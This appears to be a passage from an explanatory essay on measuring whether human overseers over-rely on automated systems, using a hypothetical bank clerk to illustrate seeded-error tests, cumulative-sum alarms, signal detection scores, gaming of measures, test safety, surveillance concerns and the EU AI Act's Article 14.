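The bank can update a cumulative sum after every seeded error instead of comparing two fixed periods. Okumura's team used this kind of score to follow endoscopists in Japan. Suppose Marta normally catches 60% of seeded errors and the bank wants an alarm if she falls to 30%.

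A miss has a probability of 0.7 at the lower catch rate and 0.4 at the normal one, so each miss adds ln(0.7/0.4), or about 0.56. Each catch subtracts ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.69. The sum never goes below zero, because otherwise a high catch rate in the spring would delay an alarm in the autumn. The bank investigates when the sum reaches 3.

If Marta misses two seeded errors, catches one, misses three, catches one and misses three more, the sum after each error is 0.56, 1.12, 0.43, 0.99, 1.55, 2.10, 1.41, 1.97, 2.53 and 3.09. The tenth error sets off the alarm.

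If her catch rate has fallen to 30%, the average step is 0.7 × 0.56 − 0.3 × 0.69, or about 0.18, so the alarm should come after roughly 16 seeded errors (3 ÷ 0.18). A fuller calculation that allows for the floor at zero gives about 14. If she still catches 60%, the average step is negative, but an unlucky run of misses will occasionally set off a false alarm.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and slower detection:

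| Alarm threshold | Seeded errors before a real fall to 30% sets off the alarm | Seeded errors between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 9 | about 46 |
| 3 | about 14 | about 160 |
| 5 | about 25 | about 1,300 |

(These are averages, and individual waits vary a lot.)

With one seeded error per working day and a threshold of 3, the bank would notice a fall to 30% in about three weeks and get a false alarm about Marta about every eight months. That seems tolerable for one clerk, but with a hundred clerks the bank would get about three false alarms a week. A threshold of 5 would cut this to one every two or three weeks, but the bank would take five weeks to notice a real fall. With either threshold, an alarm should lead to a simple check, such as another twenty seeded errors, before anyone talks about discipline.

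The chart is much worse at detecting a small decline. If Marta slips from 60% to 50%, it takes about 51 seeded errors on average to raise an alarm, which is ten weeks at one a day. If her catch rate drifts down slowly, she may be well below 50% before the sum reaches 3. The bank also needs an accurate baseline. If it assumes she normally catches 60% when she actually catches 50%, the chart will raise an alarm about every 51 seeded errors even though her performance hasn't changed.

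### How people game the measures

Most of these indicators record an action that usually accompanies checking, and people can learn to perform the action without checking. Tesla drivers learned to nudge the steering wheel when the car reminded them to pay attention. If Marta's bank made her wait twenty seconds before approving a transfer, she could spend the time on her phone. If the bank counted how often she opened a customer's history, she could open every one and read none. The bank's figures would improve while her checking stayed the same, or got worse because the extra clicks took time.

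Seeded errors are harder to game because the surest way to catch them is to check. But if the bank scores only caught and missed errors, Marta could get a perfect score by marking every transfer "hold". The airport system in Buser's study had this weakness, since it recorded found and missed items but gave no usable count of false alarms. The number of rejected bags could not substitute for that count, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons, such as large bottles of liquid.

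Employers have reasons to game the measure too. A bank that wants to convince a regulator that its clerks are alert can seed obvious errors. An outside body could choose the errors, or at least check that they are about as hard to spot as real ones.

The bank might sensibly use logs of time and clicks to decide where to look more closely, without setting targets for either measure. It could then seed extra errors into the work of clerks whose logs had changed. Clerks would have less to gain from faking a check, though those who guessed how the selection worked could still avoid attention.

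### Proposals from 2026

One weakness of these measures is that seeded errors may be unlike the machine's own. To address this, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper about AI systems that write, defend and test software, proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on the machine's real errors by the miss rate on errors seeded independently. A ratio of 1 means the checker does equally well on both, and a higher ratio means the checker misses the machine's errors more often than the seeded ones.

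Suppose half of Marta's transfers are easy and half are hard. The software is wrong in 0.2% of the easy ones and 1.8% of the hard ones, and Marta misses 20% of the errors in easy transfers and 60% in hard ones. If the bank splits seeded errors evenly between easy and hard transfers, she misses 40% of them. But 90% of the software's own errors are in hard transfers, so she misses 56% of the software's errors overall. The ratio of the two miss rates is 1.4, and her 60% catch rate on seeded errors overstates her real catch rate, which is 44%.

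To calculate the ratio, the bank would have to look for the real errors that Marta missed, and seeded errors were supposed to make that search unnecessary. An occasional audit might be enough. Ghanem's central claim is that AI systems built from the same underlying material will fail together when they write, defend and test software, but this is still a hypothesis.

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes estimating how busy a submarine operator is from data the vessel already records, without eye trackers or body sensors. More than 15 tracked contacts, or three manoeuvres in an hour, would count as a high load. The software would then handle more of the minor cybersecurity alerts and send the operator the important ones. The load estimate would show when over-reliance was likely, but not whether a particular operator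 was over-relying.

Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that sending people fewer alerts could teach them to approve whatever remains. They would therefore log every alert the software handled alone and require people to review some cases. They suggest judging the arrangement partly by the catch rate relative to the operator's capacity. Nobody has yet tested whether the vessel's data predict worse reviewing.

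Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, are designing tests for employers who want to know how well someone works with AI. They would measure a person's own understanding with the AI switched off, and score checking tasks with signal detection theory. In its simplest form, this theory combines hits and false alarms into one measure of discrimination:

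d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of errors that the person flags, F is the share of correct outputs that the person flags, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A clerk who flags 60% of errors and 1% of correct verdicts has a d′ of about 2.6. One who flags 80% of errors and 10% of correct verdicts has a d′ of about 2.1. The second clerk catches more errors but is worse at telling them from correct verdicts, and would no longer gain by flagging everything.

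Peh and colleagues point out that a question loses its value once it circulates among candidates. The same would apply to seeded errors if clerks discussed them. They report about 700 simulated runs and tests of the grading, but have not shown that the scores can be used to detect a worker's growing over-reliance.

The click patterns that Liu and colleagues identified and the offloading score of Padmakumar and colleagues are further along, because the researchers tested them on people. But those tests covered only single sessions, and nobody has tested either measure as a warning sign over months of ordinary work.

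### Is it safe to plant errors in real work?

The clearest objection to seeded errors is that a test can cause the harm it was meant to prevent. In April 2006, a screener in Atlanta saw what looked like an explosive and pressed the button that should have identified it as a test. According to AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown*, the software failed to respond, so she told her supervisor, and officials closed the checkpoints for two hours. The Los Angeles Times' *A 'Suspicious Image' Disrupts Atlanta Airport* reported that the shutdown affected at least 120 flights.

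The screener passed the test, but the test still caused harm. A seeded test therefore has to be safe whether the person catches the error or misses it. Anthropic's experiment covered the second case by making sure that the dangerous command never ran. Marta's bank would have to cover both, by blocking every seeded payment and telling her that it was a test before she froze a real customer's account.

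In some jobs, no safeguard would make it safe to test people with planted errors during live operations. Radar interference led a Patriot battery to fire at a missile that didn't exist, so nobody should add fictional missiles to the display of a live battery in automatic mode. A hospital could hide the software's box around a real polyp to see whether the doctor found the polyp unaided, but the doctor might miss it and leave it in the patient. Simulators and recorded cases are safer, although people know they are being tested.

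### Surveillance and extra work

Workers may reasonably object to an employer that records their eye movements, clicks and pauses. Seeded errors are less intrusive, because they reveal only how someone handled a particular case. But some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their hit rates, which are often too noisy to use that way. In the last six months of Buser's data, 82% of screeners had seen too few fictional items for their hit rates to reach a reliability of 0.8.

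An employer could promise to use individual results only for training and to report everything else as group averages. This would also give people less reason to game the measure. But averages can hide a clerk who abruptly stops checking, so early warning requires some individual data, and workers would have to trust the employer not to use those data against them.

Seeded errors also take time, which matters most under time pressure. In the earlier example, overruling a verdict took Marta five extra minutes of paperwork. If the bank seeded six errors a day and she caught 60%, she would lose about 18 minutes a day. The bank could avoid nearly all of that by telling her the error was a test as soon as she marks the transfer "hold".

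Seeding a few errors on both busy and quiet days would be better than stopping tests during busy periods, which would leave the bank with no information about the hours when time pressure is most likely to reduce checking. The bank could then compare the catch rates, provided it used the same mix of easy and hard cases on both kinds of day.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers understand each system's limits, override its output and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias.

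These rules don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure over-reliance. It sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't mention seeded errors or unassisted tests. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, it generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how often they catch a wrong match.

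Operators' awareness of the risks is a weak substitute for measuring their reliance. In Wu's survey, programmers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. They also think that the Act's focus on providers neglects causes of automation bias in the design and the workplace. Marta's sixty-second limit, for instance, comes from her bank, not the software provider.

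*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways regulators could check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has been told about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and record whether they notice and correct wrong outputs. The checklist is cheap, but an organisation could pass it even if its overseers approve everything. Observation provides evidence of how well overseers catch errors, but it needs expert staff, and the results may not apply to another workplace or a new version of the software.

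Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing people when the answers are unclear. They warn that, without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. These could eventually call for tests of human performance. For now, EU rules can require a baggage screener with a low hit rate to retrain, but Article 14 sets no comparable minimum for a person who oversees an AI system.
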